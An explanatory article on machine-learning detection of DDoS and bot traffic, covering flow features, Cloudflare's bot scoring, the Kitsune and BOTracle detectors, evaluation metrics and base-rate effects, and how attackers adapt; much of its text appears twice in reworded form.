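# Machine-learning detection of DDoS and bot traffic when attackers adapt

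## What traffic detectors do and how attackers adapt to them

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack tries to put a website or network out of use by sending it traffic from many machines at once. A bot is a program that visits websites or services automatically, sometimes openly, as a search engine's crawler does, and sometimes while posing as a person. Anyone who runs a public website has to deal with both, and in each case must quickly separate the unwanted traffic from ordinary users without turning many of those users away. Operators leave much of this sorting to machine learning, software that learns to tell the two apart from examples of past traffic. Researchers often report accuracy close to 100% on recorded traffic. But attackers change what they send once something starts to block them, so a detector's value depends on how accurate it remains when they do.

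The sorting has to be automatic because the attacks are short. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries and filters traffic for other people's websites, stopped 18.2 million network-layer DDoS attacks (floods of raw packets rather than web requests) in the third quarter of 2026. About 96% of them ended in under ten minutes, before an analyst would normally open the alert, and 98% stayed below 1 gigabit per second. These figures cover only attacks that Cloudflare's own systems recognised, so they are a fair guide to size and duration but don't show how many attacks those systems missed.

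### Packets, flows and features

Data crosses the internet in packets, each with a header that holds the sender's and receiver's addresses and some technical settings, and usually a piece of content. Early network detectors searched the content, but according to Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, this takes a lot of computing per packet and doesn't work on encrypted traffic. Most detectors therefore now use summaries of the traffic. A flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection, and routers can export each flow as a single record in a format such as NetFlow or IPFIX. The router groups packets that share five values (both addresses, both port numbers and the protocol) and records how long the exchange lasted and how many packets and bytes it involved. In *Deep Learning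 for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) write that flow records take little storage and protect privacy, but the detector has to infer malicious intent from traffic patterns alone.

A feature is any measured property that a detector takes as input, such as packet size or the number of requests per minute. Choosing features is hard because one packet on its own often reveals nothing. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, give the example of a SYN packet, the message with which a computer asks a server to open a connection. Identical SYN packets may come from a new visitor or from an attacker sending millions of them, so a detector has to consider what else has arrived recently and from whom. El Mahdaouy and colleagues similarly criticize detectors that judge each flow record separately, since the evidence of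 an attack may lie in the relation between many flows from many hosts. This is a significant problem for detecting DDoS attacks, where each participating machine can send only a modest amount of traffic.

Website detectors usually examine traffic one request at a time. A request is the message a browser sends to ask for a page or an image. The detectors take features from the request's headers (lines that give the browser's name and preferences), from earlier requests in the same visit, and from the browser's properties.

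### Kinds of attack and kinds of bot

*Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024) divides DDoS attacks by what the attacker exhausts, a common way to classify them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the guide with the FBI and a body that shares threat information among US states and localities.

Volume-based attacks fill the target's link to the internet. The attacker may use a botnet, a large set of hijacked computers or household devices that all send traffic at once. Or the attacker may use reflection, sending small queries to public servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, so that the servers send much larger answers to the victim. These attacks can succeed with much less traffic than the record attacks used. Cloudflare (2026) estimates that 100 megabits per second will overwhelm a server or website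 and that 100 gigabits per second will knock most unprotected data centres offline.

Protocol-based attacks use up the capacity of network equipment or of the part of a server that handles connections. Each request to open a connection makes the server set aside a little memory and wait, and enough unfinished requests leave no room for real ones. In these attacks, the number of packets matters more than their size. Cloudflare reports that some attackers combine a high packet rate with low bandwidth, or the reverse, depending on which weakness they are targeting.

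Application-layer attacks consume the processing power of the program that answers requests, for instance by repeatedly requesting pages that take a lot of processing to produce. They are harder to detect than floods of malformed or unsolicited packets, which look abnormal on arrival, because they can consist of complete, valid requests of the kind that customers also send. The types of attack overlap. Cloudflare classifies floods against DNS servers, which translate names into internet addresses, as network-layer attacks, although they exhaust the servers' capacity to answer queries, and CISA notes that attackers combine techniques.

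Bots have a wider range of purposes. OWASP's *Category:Automated Threat*, a page kept by a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, has 21 entries. Scraping, for example, is the bulk copying of a site's content or prices. F5's *Bots, Fraud, and the OWASP Automated Threats Project (Overview)* defines two more: credential stuffing is mass login attempts to find out which stolen pairs of username and password still work, and advertising fraud is false clicks and fraudulent display of advertisements. In all three, the operator needs the website to keep responding, and his traffic can be less conspicuous than that of an attacker who wants to overload the site. Most site owners also want search engines to crawl their pages, so a detector that only recognised automation would still leave them to decide which bots to admit.

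### One request through a detector

Cloudflare's public documentation describes how its system handles a request. The system collects the request's features, then first uses fixed rules to compare the request with a database of fingerprints of known malicious software. A confident match settles the classification. A machine-learning model scores most of the remaining requests. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, scores range from 1 to 99, where 1 means that the request almost certainly came from a program and 99 means that it almost certainly came from a person. Cloudflare labels scores from 2 to 29 "likely automated" and scores of 30 or higher "likely human".

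The website's owner writes a rule that compares the score with a threshold and then allows the request, blocks it, or challenges it with a test that a person passes easily. An online bank might block every login that scores 1 and challenge all others below 30. A newspaper that depends on casual readers might block only requests that score 1 and allow the rest.

A model of this sort learns from a working definition of "human", which is always a proxy for whether the visitor is actually a person. In the August 2026 edition of the same page, Cloudflare describes its model's target as, for example, the probability that a visitor would solve a challenge. With that target, a bot that solves challenges counts as human, however accurately the model predicts challenge-solving.

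*BOTracle* (Kadel, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a detection system for a large online shop that can postpone its verdict. Simple rules handle the obvious cases. A model then classifies the client from the technical details of a single request, and if its confidence is below a set level, the system waits for more requests. A second model examines a graph of the pages the client has visited and the moves between them, and the system can wait again if this model needs more data. Working in stages saves computing, and waiting is sometimes necessary because a single request shows no browsing behaviour. However, an attacker who needs only one or two requests per visit could finish before the system reaches a verdict.

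### The signals and the fixed rules

Bot detectors use roughly four kinds of signal. The network address shows where a connection comes from, and an operator can check it against lists of addresses with a bad record. Protocol details are the small technical choices a program makes when it opens a connection and writes its headers, which vary between programs. The browser fingerprint consists of device and browser properties that a website can read, such as screen size or the browser's declared name and version. Behaviour covers the order in which a visitor opens pages, the pauses between them, and whether the visitor buys anything.

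Detectors at both ends of this range use fixed rules alongside the learned model. Kadel and colleagues flag clients that identify themselves as automation software, clients that lack features of the browser they claim to be, visits at suspiciously even intervals, and windows too small for anyone to read. Cloudflare sends a small script to the visitor's browser to detect "headless" browsers, which run without a visible window or a person operating them. According to Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines*, pattern matching catches simple bots, while sophisticated ones call for machine learning and analysis of behaviour.

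Rules are fast, and an engineer can see exactly why one fired, but they make mistakes. Cloudflare gives the lowest score to any request in which the browser's name is missing, and warns that this often affects employees whose company network removes the name. Rules can also supply a model's training labels. Kadel and colleagues had no reliable labels for their shop's traffic, so they used rules and assumptions about clients to label part of it, and trained a model on the result. A model can generalise from such labels, for example by learning that self-declared bots also visit certain pages at regular times, but its training data contain no confirmed example of a bot that broke none of the rules.

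### Learning from attacks or from normal traffic

One of the two main designs for a machine-learning detector is the classifier, which learns from labelled examples of normal and attack traffic. An expert collects and labels the traffic and trains the model, which the operator then runs on live traffic. Mirsky and colleagues object that labelling is slow and expensive and that normal traffic differs from one network to the next. Their main objection is that a classifier can recognize only the classes in its training set, and nobody can collect every kind of attack in advance.

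Kitsune is an anomaly detector that learns from normal traffic only and raises an alert when something departs from it. For every packet, it calculates 23 statistics over each of five time windows, which reach from a tenth of a second to a minute into the past, giving 115 features. The statistics describe the size and number of recent packets from the sender, the delays between them, and the relation between traffic in the two directions. Kitsune keeps each statistic as a running total instead of storing old packets, so an update takes the same amount of computation however busy the connection has been. The weight of past values in the total fades by a factor of 2^(−λt) after t seconds, and a larger λ gives a shorter memory.

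The learning part consists of autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network whose task is to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a layer with fewer units than there are inputs. It cannot simply copy, so it has to pick up regularities, for example that on this network many packets per second usually go with large packets. Traffic that follows the same regularities comes out nearly intact. Traffic that breaks them comes out distorted, and the distortion is the anomaly score:

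RMSE(x, y) = √( Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n )

Here x is the list of n features, y is the network's reproduction of it, and the sum runs over all n. Kitsune groups features that rise and fall together, gives each group a small autoencoder, and feeds the autoencoders' errors into a final one that learns which combinations of errors are usual. In the simplest version, the threshold is the largest score in training, and the operator can multiply it by a factor of 1 or more to make the system less sensitive.

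Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on a network of eight surveillance cameras and on a small wireless network of household devices, one of which they infected with real botnet software. In each test, Kitsune learned from the first million packets. It did about as well as methods that could go over the whole data set repeatedly, and it ran on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. But camera traffic is very regular. On a shop's website, a sale or a mention on television can multiply the visitors within minutes, so unusual traffic is much less likely to be hostile. The design also depends on clean training traffic, and Mirsky and colleagues concede that an intruder already present during training may pass as normal. They suggest running a rule-based system alongside Kitsune, because such systems raise far fewer false alarms, although they miss unknown attacks.

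Commercial systems use both classifiers and anomaly detectors. Cloudflare's main engine is a classifier. Cloudflare has also offered an engine that learns a baseline for each customer's site and flags outliers. By August 2026 it was retiring that engine, but it has announced a newer generation of anomaly detection that also starts from what is legitimate on each site. An attacker may be able to get past a classifier with any traffic that is sufficiently unlike known attacks. To get past an anomaly detector, the attacker has to imitate the target's ordinary traffic, which requires knowing something about it.

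### Counting hits and errors

Suppose that a detector judges 10,000 requests, of which 1,000 come from bots.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests from bots | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Requests from people | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 bot requests and 90 of 9,000 legitimate ones. Its detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of bot traffic it flags, 90%. Its evasion rate is the share of bot traffic it misses, 10%. Its false positive rate is the share of legitimate traffic it flags, 1%. The share of flagged requests that came from people, here 90 of 990 or one in eleven, also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is automated.

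A stricter threshold catches more bots but inconveniences more people, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at which it was measured. Mirsky and colleagues report how many malicious packets Kitsune caught with the threshold set to flag one normal packet in a thousand, and again with it set to flag none. Researchers also use the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen malicious item a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the very low false positive rates that a busy website needs.

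Detection rates also depend on what is counted. Kitsune's figures are shares of packets, while others count flows, requests or whole visits. A detector that catches a scraper on its fiftieth request has a detection rate of 100% by visits, even though the scraper may already have fetched 49 pages.

### What adaptation costs the attacker

An adaptive attacker changes their traffic in response to the defence, using whatever they know about it. This can be as simple as trying another address when requests from one stop working. Some changes are harder than others. Kadel and colleagues don't quantify the difficulty, but their account of which signals a bot's developer can easily change supports a rough ranking.

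The address is the easiest signal for an attacker to change, and Kadel and colleagues write that detection models seldom rely on identity signals of this kind because they are so easy to manipulate. Residential proxies have weakened these signals further. A residential proxy is a home internet connection that carries other people's traffic for a fee, so the website sees the address of an ordinary household. Companies rent out access to large pools of these connections. Some householders agree to this in return for money or a free app, while others don't know that a program on one of their devices is doing it. This traffic costs the attacker more than traffic from a rented server, but the defender can no longer assume that people browse from homes and bots from data centres, and blocking the address may also block the family that lives there. Research has relied on the same assumption. Kadel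 and colleagues describe an earlier system, Botcha, whose developers used traffic from cloud providers' addresses as their known bots, which would have left out any bot behind a household connection.

Attackers also alter surface properties, such as the declared browser or screen size, and vary packets that used to be identical. Kadel and colleagues accept that bots can forge these properties. Forgery is harder when a detector checks the properties against each other, because the attacker must keep them all consistent. Many bot operators solve this by running a real browser, which uses more computing per visit. Attackers vary the packets in floods too. Cloudflare (2025) describes a 29.7-terabit-per-second attack that randomised various packet attributes, and says its systems stopped it without human help. Detectors can use the volume of an attack that size as a signal, which changing the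 packets does not hide.

Slowing down reduces an attacker's output. A scraper that sends requests at a tenth of the rate takes ten times as long or needs ten times as many addresses. A DDoS attacker can't compensate by taking longer, because the server fails only if enough requests arrive at once. If a server fails at 100,000 requests per second, an attacker whose machines each send 100 requests per second needs 1,000 machines. If each machine sends one request every ten seconds, about the pace of a person reading, the attacker needs a million.

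Imitating human behaviour is probably the most demanding way for attackers to adapt. A bot's developer does not normally know how people move through a particular site, because only the site's owner has that record. Kadel and colleagues add that a bot that behaves like a person gives up its speed and tirelessness, which are much of the reason for using a bot. I would not assume these difficulties are fixed, however.

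## What traffic detectors do and how attackers adapt to them

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack tries to put a website or network out of use by sending it traffic from many machines at once. A bot is a program that visits websites or services automatically, sometimes openly, as a search engine's crawler does, and sometimes while posing as a person. Operators of public websites have to separate unwanted traffic of both kinds from ordinary users quickly, without turning away many of those users. They leave much of this work to machine-learning software, which learns from past traffic how to tell the two apart. Researchers often report accuracy close to 100% on recorded traffic. But attackers change what they send once something starts to block them, so a detector's value depends on how accurate it remains after they adapt.

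Detectors have to sort traffic automatically because most attacks are short. Cloudflare (2026), which carries and filters traffic for other people's websites, stopped 18.2 million network-layer DDoS attacks (floods of raw packets rather than web requests) in the third quarter of 2026. About 96% ended in under ten minutes, before an analyst would normally have opened the alert, and 98% stayed below 1 gigabit per second. The count includes only attacks that Cloudflare's systems recognised, so it is a fair guide to the attacks' size and duration but does not show how many those systems missed.

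### Packets, flows and features

Data crosses the internet in packets, small units that each carry a header, with the addresses of sender and receiver and some technical settings, and usually some content. Early network detectors searched the content. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that this takes a great deal of computing and does not work on encrypted traffic. Many detectors therefore now use summaries of flows. A flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection, and routers can export each flow as a single record in a format such as NetFlow or IPFIX. The router groups packets that share five values (both addresses, both port numbers and the protocol) and records how long the exchange lasted and how many packets and bytes it involved. El Mahdaouy, Oualil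 and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that flow records take little computing to process and preserve users' privacy, but the detector has to infer malicious intent from traffic patterns alone.

A feature is any measured property that a detector takes as input, such as packet size or the number of requests per minute. Choosing features is hard because a single packet often reveals nothing on its own. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, give the example of a SYN packet, the message a computer sends to ask a server to open a connection. The packet looks the same whether it comes from a new visitor or is one of millions from an attacker, so a detector also needs to know what else has arrived recently and from whom. El Mahdaouy and colleagues similarly criticize detectors that judge each flow record separately,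 since the evidence of an attack may lie in the relation between many flows from many hosts. This criticism applies strongly to DDoS, where each participating machine can send only a modest amount of traffic.

Website traffic detectors usually examine individual requests, the messages a browser sends to ask for a page or an image. They use features from the request's headers (lines that identify the browser and its preferences), earlier requests in the same visit, and the browser's own properties.

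### Kinds of attack and kinds of bot

DDoS attacks are commonly classified by which resource the attacker exhausts, as in *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the FBI and a body that shares threat information among US states and localities.

Volume-based attacks fill the target's link to the internet. The attacker may send traffic from a botnet, a large set of hijacked computers or household devices, all at once. He may also use reflection, sending small queries to public servers with the victim's address forged as the sender's, so that the servers send much larger answers to the victim. Attacks can succeed without record-breaking traffic. Cloudflare (2026), in its report on the first half of the year, estimates that 100 megabits per second will overwhelm a server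 or website and that 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centres offline.

Protocol-based attacks use up the capacity of network equipment or of the part of a server that handles connections. Each request to open a connection makes the server set aside a little memory and wait, so enough unfinished requests leave no room for real ones. The number of packets matters more than their size in these attacks. Cloudflare reports that some attackers combine a high packet rate with low bandwidth, or the reverse, depending on which weakness they are targeting.

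Application-layer attacks use up the processing power of the program that answers requests, for instance by repeatedly requesting pages that take work to produce. They are harder to detect than floods of malformed or unsolicited packets, which look unusual on arrival, because they can consist of complete, valid requests of the kind that customers also send. The categories overlap. Cloudflare classifies floods against DNS servers, which translate domain names into IP addresses, as network-layer attacks, although they exhaust the servers' capacity to answer queries. CISA notes that attackers also combine techniques.

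Bots have a wider range of purposes. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, lists 21 automated threats in *Category:Automated Threat*. One is scraping, the bulk copying of a site's content or prices. F5's *Bots, Fraud, and the OWASP Automated Threats Project (Overview)* briefly defines two others, credential stuffing (mass login attempts to find out which stolen pairs of username and password still work) and advertising fraud (false clicks and fraudulent display of advertisements). In all three, the operator needs the website to stay up and respond, so he can keep his traffic low, which an attacker trying to overload the site cannot do to the same degree. Some automation is also welcome, since most site owners want to appear in search engines, so a detector that only recognised automation would still leave the owner to decide which bots to admit.

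### One request through a detector

Cloudflare's public documentation describes how its detection system scores a request. The system first collects the request's features. Fixed rules then compare the request with a database of fingerprints of known malicious software, and a confident match immediately gets the lowest score. A machine-learning model scores most of the remaining requests. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, scores range from 1, meaning the request almost certainly came from a program, to 99, meaning it almost certainly came from a person. The company labels scores from 2 to 29 "likely automated" and scores of 30 or more "likely human".

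The website's owner writes a rule that compares the score with a threshold and then allows the request, blocks it, or challenges it with a test that a person should pass easily. An online bank might block logins that score 1 and challenge any others that score below 30. A newspaper that depends on casual readers might block only requests that score 1 and allow the rest.

A model of this sort needs a definition of "human" to learn from, and that definition is usually a proxy. In the August 2026 edition of the same page, Cloudflare gives the probability that a visitor would solve a challenge as an example of its model's target. If the model is trained on that target, a bot that solves challenges counts as human, however accurate the model's predictions are.

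*BOTracle* (Kadel, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for a large online shop that can postpone its verdict on whether a client is a bot. Simple rules handle the obvious cases. A model then assesses the technical details of a single request, and if its confidence falls below a set level, the system waits for the client to make more requests. A further model examines the client's path through the site, as a graph of pages and the moves between them, and can also defer a verdict. This arrangement saves computing, and waiting is sometimes necessary because a single request shows no browsing behavior. Kadel and colleagues mention that an earlier system, BotGraph, which also judged paths through a site, had trouble with the shortest visits, in which bots and people look alike. An attacker who needs only one or two requests per visit could exploit this weakness.

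### The signals and the fixed rules

Bot detectors use roughly four kinds of signal. The network address shows where a connection comes from, and operators can check it against lists of addresses with a bad record. Protocol details are the technical choices a program makes when it opens a connection and writes its headers, which vary between programs. The browser fingerprint is the set of device and browser properties a website can read, such as screen size or the browser's declared name and version. Behaviour includes the order in which a visitor opens pages, the pauses between them, and whether the visitor ever buys anything.

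Fixed rules work alongside the learned model on several of these signals. Kadel and colleagues flag clients that identify themselves as automation software, clients whose capabilities do not match the browser they claim to be, visits at suspiciously even intervals, and browser windows too small for anyone to read. Cloudflare can also send a small script to the visitor's browser to detect "headless" browsers, which run with no visible window and no person operating them. Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines* describes using pattern matching to catch simple bots, and machine learning and behavioural analysis for sophisticated ones.

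Rules are fast, and an engineer can see exactly why one fired, but they can still be wrong. Cloudflare gives a score of 1 to any request in which the browser's name is missing, and warns that this often affects employees whose company network strips the name out. Rules can also shape the model through its training labels. Kadel and colleagues had no labels for their shop's traffic, so they used rules and assumptions about clients to label part of it, and trained on the result. A model can learn patterns from such labels that the rules don't cover, for example that self-declared bots also visit certain pages at regular times. But the labelled bots are unlikely to include any that broke none of the rules.

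### Learning from attacks or from normal traffic

Machine-learning detectors come in two main designs. One is a classifier: an expert collects normal and attack traffic, labels it, and trains a model to distinguish the two, which the operator then runs on live traffic. Mirsky and colleagues object that labelling is slow and expensive, that "normal" differs between networks, and that a classifier can recognize only the classes in its training set, while nobody can collect every kind of attack in advance.

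Kitsune is an anomaly detector that learns from normal traffic only and raises an alert when something departs from it. For every packet, it calculates 23 statistics over each of five time windows, from the last tenth of a second to the last minute, which gives 115 features. The statistics describe the size and number of recent packets from the sender, the delays between them, and the relation between traffic in the two directions. Each statistic is a running total in which the weight of a past value is multiplied by 2^(−λt) after t seconds, and a larger λ gives a shorter memory. Kitsune therefore doesn't store old packets, and each update takes the same amount of computation however many packets the connection has carried.

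The learning part consists of autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network whose task is to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a layer with fewer units than there are inputs. It cannot simply copy, so it has to pick up regularities, for example that on this network many packets per second usually go with large packets. Traffic that follows the same regularities comes out nearly intact. Traffic that breaks them comes out distorted, and the distortion is the anomaly score:

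RMSE(x, y) = √( Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n )

Here x is the list of n features, y is the network's reproduction of x, and the sum runs over all n features. Kitsune groups features that rise and fall together, gives each group a small autoencoder, and feeds the errors from these into a final autoencoder that learns which combinations of errors are usual. In the simplest version, the threshold is the largest score from training. The operator can multiply this threshold by a factor of 1 or more to make the system less sensitive.

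Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on a network of eight surveillance cameras and on a small wireless network of household devices, one of which they infected with real botnet software. In each test, Kitsune learned from the first million packets. It did about as well as methods that could go over the whole data set repeatedly, and it ran on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. Camera traffic is very regular, though. On a shop's website, a sale or a mention on television can multiply the visitors within minutes, so unusual traffic is a much weaker sign of an attack. The design also depends on clean training traffic, and its developers concede that an intruder already present during training may pass as normal. They suggest running a rule-based system alongside Kitsune where this is a concern, because such systems raise far fewer false alarms, although they miss unknown attacks.

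Commercial systems mix classifiers and anomaly detectors. Cloudflare's main engine is a classifier. The company has also offered an engine that learns a baseline for each customer's site and flags outliers, but it was retiring that engine by August 2026. Its newer anomaly detection also starts from what is legitimate on each site. An attacker must avoid looking like known attacks to get past a classifier, and a sufficiently new form of traffic may be enough. Getting past an anomaly detector requires knowing something about the target's ordinary traffic in order to imitate it.

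### Counting hits and errors

Suppose that a detector judges 10,000 requests, of which 1,000 come from bots.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests from bots | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Requests from people | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of bot traffic that the detector flags, here 900 of 1,000 requests, or 90%. The evasion rate is the share it misses, 10%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate traffic that it flags, 90 of 9,000 requests, or 1%. The share of flagged requests that came from people (here 90 of 990, or one in eleven) also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is automated.

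A stricter threshold catches more bots but also inconveniences more people, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Mirsky and colleagues, for example, report how many malicious packets Kitsune caught with the threshold set to flag one normal packet in a thousand, and with it set to flag none. Researchers also summarize performance over all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen malicious item a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the very low false positive rates that a busy website needs.

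Reported results also depend on the unit counted. Kitsune's figures are shares of packets, while other researchers count flows, requests or whole visits. A detector that catches every scraper on its fiftieth request has a detection rate of 100% by visits, but it may have let each scraper take 49 pages.

### What adaptation costs the attacker

An adaptive attacker changes his traffic in response to the defence, using whatever he knows about it. This can take little skill, such as trying another address when requests from one stop working. Some changes are harder than others. Kadel and colleagues don't quantify the difficulty, but their account of which signals a bot's developer can easily change supports a rough ranking.

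The IP address is the easiest signal for an attacker to change. Kadel and colleagues write that detection models seldom use identity signals such as the address because these are so easy to manipulate. Residential proxies have made the address even less reliable. A residential proxy is a home internet connection that carries other people's traffic for a fee, and companies rent out access to large pools of them. Some householders agree to this in return for money or a free app, while others do not know that a program on one of their devices is doing it. Traffic sent through a residential proxy reaches the website from an ordinary household's address. These connections cost the attacker more than a rented server, but defenders can no longer assume that people browse from homes and bots from data centres, and blocking an address may also block the family that lives there. Research has relied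 on the same assumption. Kadel and colleagues describe a system called Botcha whose developers used traffic from cloud providers' addresses as their benchmark for bots, which would have excluded any bot behind a household connection.

Attackers next alter surface properties, such as the declared browser, the screen size, or parts of packets that used to be identical. This is harder when a detector checks the properties against each other, because the attacker has to keep them all consistent. Some bots run a real browser instead, which uses more computing per visit. Attackers also vary the packets in floods. Cloudflare (2025) describes an attack of 29.7 terabits per second that randomised various packet attributes, and reports that its systems stopped it without human help. Detectors can use the volume of an attack that large as a signal, which changing the packets does not hide.

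Slowing traffic down reduces an attacker's output. A scraper that sends a tenth of the requests takes ten times as long or needs ten times as many addresses. Slowing down is a bigger problem for a DDoS attacker. If a server fails at 100,000 requests per second, an attacker whose machines each send 100 requests per second needs 1,000 machines. If each machine sends only one request every ten seconds, which is closer to the pace of a person reading, the attacker needs a million.

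Imitating human behaviour is probably the most demanding disguise for attackers. A bot's developer does not normally know how people move through a particular site, while the site's owner has a record of it. Kadel and colleagues add that a bot which behaves like a person gives up its speed and tirelessness, which are much of the reason for using a bot. Imitation may become easier, however. They cite experiments in which See and others could still tell people from bots by mouse movements and typing, but expected the artificial versions to improve. Field tests with known bots are needed to measure how often each kind of disguise succeeds.

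### What the attacker knows

Which of these changes an attacker can target well depends on what he knows about the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the usual levels of knowledge. With white-box knowledge, he has full access to the detector and can work out where it draws the line between normal and malicious traffic. With black-box knowledge, he cannot see inside the detector, but he can submit traffic and learn from its verdicts. With gray-box knowledge, he knows only part of the detector, such as some of its features or the type of algorithm without its settings. An attacker with no feedback never finds out how the detector judged his traffic.

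For network intrusion detection, Apruzzese and colleagues think the most realistic attacker has a partial idea of the features but no access to the trained model, its training data or its output. Anyone with expertise can guess that a detector looks at durations and byte counts. But the model sits on one of the organisation's best-protected machines, and an attacker who had broken into that machine would not need subtle disguises. The training data, which an attacker would have to alter to corrupt the learning, is similarly protected. The detector's alerts go to an administrator's console, where the attacker can't see them, and every probe is further suspicious traffic that may set off another alarm. Some attackers have more access. A determined one can buy and study a commercial product, and if a system blocks traffic automatically, the attacker can see which connections fail.

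Their attacker has already taken over a machine inside an organisation and wants to stay unnoticed. On a public website, by contrast, a visitor sees the detector's decision within a second, as a page, a challenge or a refusal, and someone who floods a site can check whether it still loads. Limited black-box knowledge is therefore a more natural assumption for bots and DDoS than for intruders in an office network, and an experiment that gives the attacker no feedback may make a website's detector look better than it is. The feedback is still coarse, because a bot's operator sees the action but not the score or the signal that exposed the bot. The defender may also train the next model on data that includes the failed attempts.

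## What arithmetic and theory say before any test

We can work out some of a detector's limits before running it on traffic. If attacks are rare, even a detector with a very low false positive rate can raise more false alarms than true ones, and people's intuition about this is usually wrong. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, when one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among 1,000,000 people, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people, so a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

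### Rare attacks and false alarms

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are malicious. If b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then

precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

Axelsson applied this formula to an imaginary office with a few dozen computers. The computers write 1,000,000 log entries a day, and two intrusions a day leave traces in ten entries each, so b is 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless entry in 100,000, precision is 66%. If the detection rate falls to 70%, precision is still 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%, even with perfect detection. When attacks are this rare, the false positive rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does.

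Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that most would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (Iannacone and Bridges, 2019) describes a 1998 test by the US defence research agency DARPA that reported false alarms per day for this reason. The test's organisers held that hundreds a day make a system almost unusable. Most later researchers reported the false alarm rate instead, since the two are proportional, though only on a given network. A rate of 0.01% means 100 false alarms a day on a site with a million legitimate daily requests and 10,000 on a site with a hundred million.

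A website's detector usually acts without an analyst, so false alarms affect visitors directly. If 0.1% of 1,000,000 requests come from bots, a detector that catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of human requests will flag 990 bot requests and 9,990 human ones, a precision of 9%. A shop that blocked every flagged request would turn away about ten human requests for each bot request. It might accept the same error rates if it instead responded with a challenge that people pass in a few seconds.

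Another response is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. By the formula, if a client in the last example sets off a second, independent alarm, the chance that it is a bot rises from 9% to 91%. But alarms about the same client are seldom independent. For example, an employee whose company network removes the browser's name will look suspicious on every request. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true positives. On a website, that would include checking whether the detector keeps flagging the same people.

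### Errors that accuracy and precision hide

A low base rate of bots can also make a failing detector look accurate. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 requests come from bots, and that the detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of people's requests. If the bots then adapt until it catches only 55%, its accuracy, the share of all requests it classifies correctly, falls only from 99.98% to 99.54%.

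| Share of bots | False positive rate | Detection rate | Bot requests missed | Human requests flagged | Accuracy | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.01% | 99% | 100 | 99 | 99.98% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 55% | 4,500 | 99 | 99.54% | 98.2% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 99% | 5,000 | 50 | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 55% | 225,000 | 50 | 77.5% | 99.98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 10 | 9,990 | 99.0% | 9.0% |
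| 0.1% | 1% | 55% | 450 | 9,990 | 98.96% | 5.2% |

In the first pair of rows, misses rise from 100 to 4,500, while accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point and precision by less than one. A program that let everything through would be 99% accurate here, so an advertised accuracy above 99% means little unless the vendor also gives the base rate. When half the traffic is automated, accuracy falls to about 77.5%, but precision hardly changes because so few people are flagged.

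An operator without ground truth has less information than the table gives. He can count flagged requests, which fall from 9,999 to 5,599 in the 1% case, but the count would fall by about as much if nearly half the bots had gone elsewhere. To tell whether the bots left or evaded detection, he has to examine the traffic that the detector let through, which his staff have no routine reason to do.

Axelsson also calculated the probability that an unflagged item is harmless. For the office he considered, it is at least 99.998%, even with a detector that catches nothing, and this did not concern him. He assumed that attacks are rare, and wrote that a site where intrusions reached 30% of activity would have a serious problem. The assumption that attacks are rare fits an office better than a public website. If half of a website's requests are automated and the detector catches 55% of them, bots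 make up 31% of the traffic it lets through.

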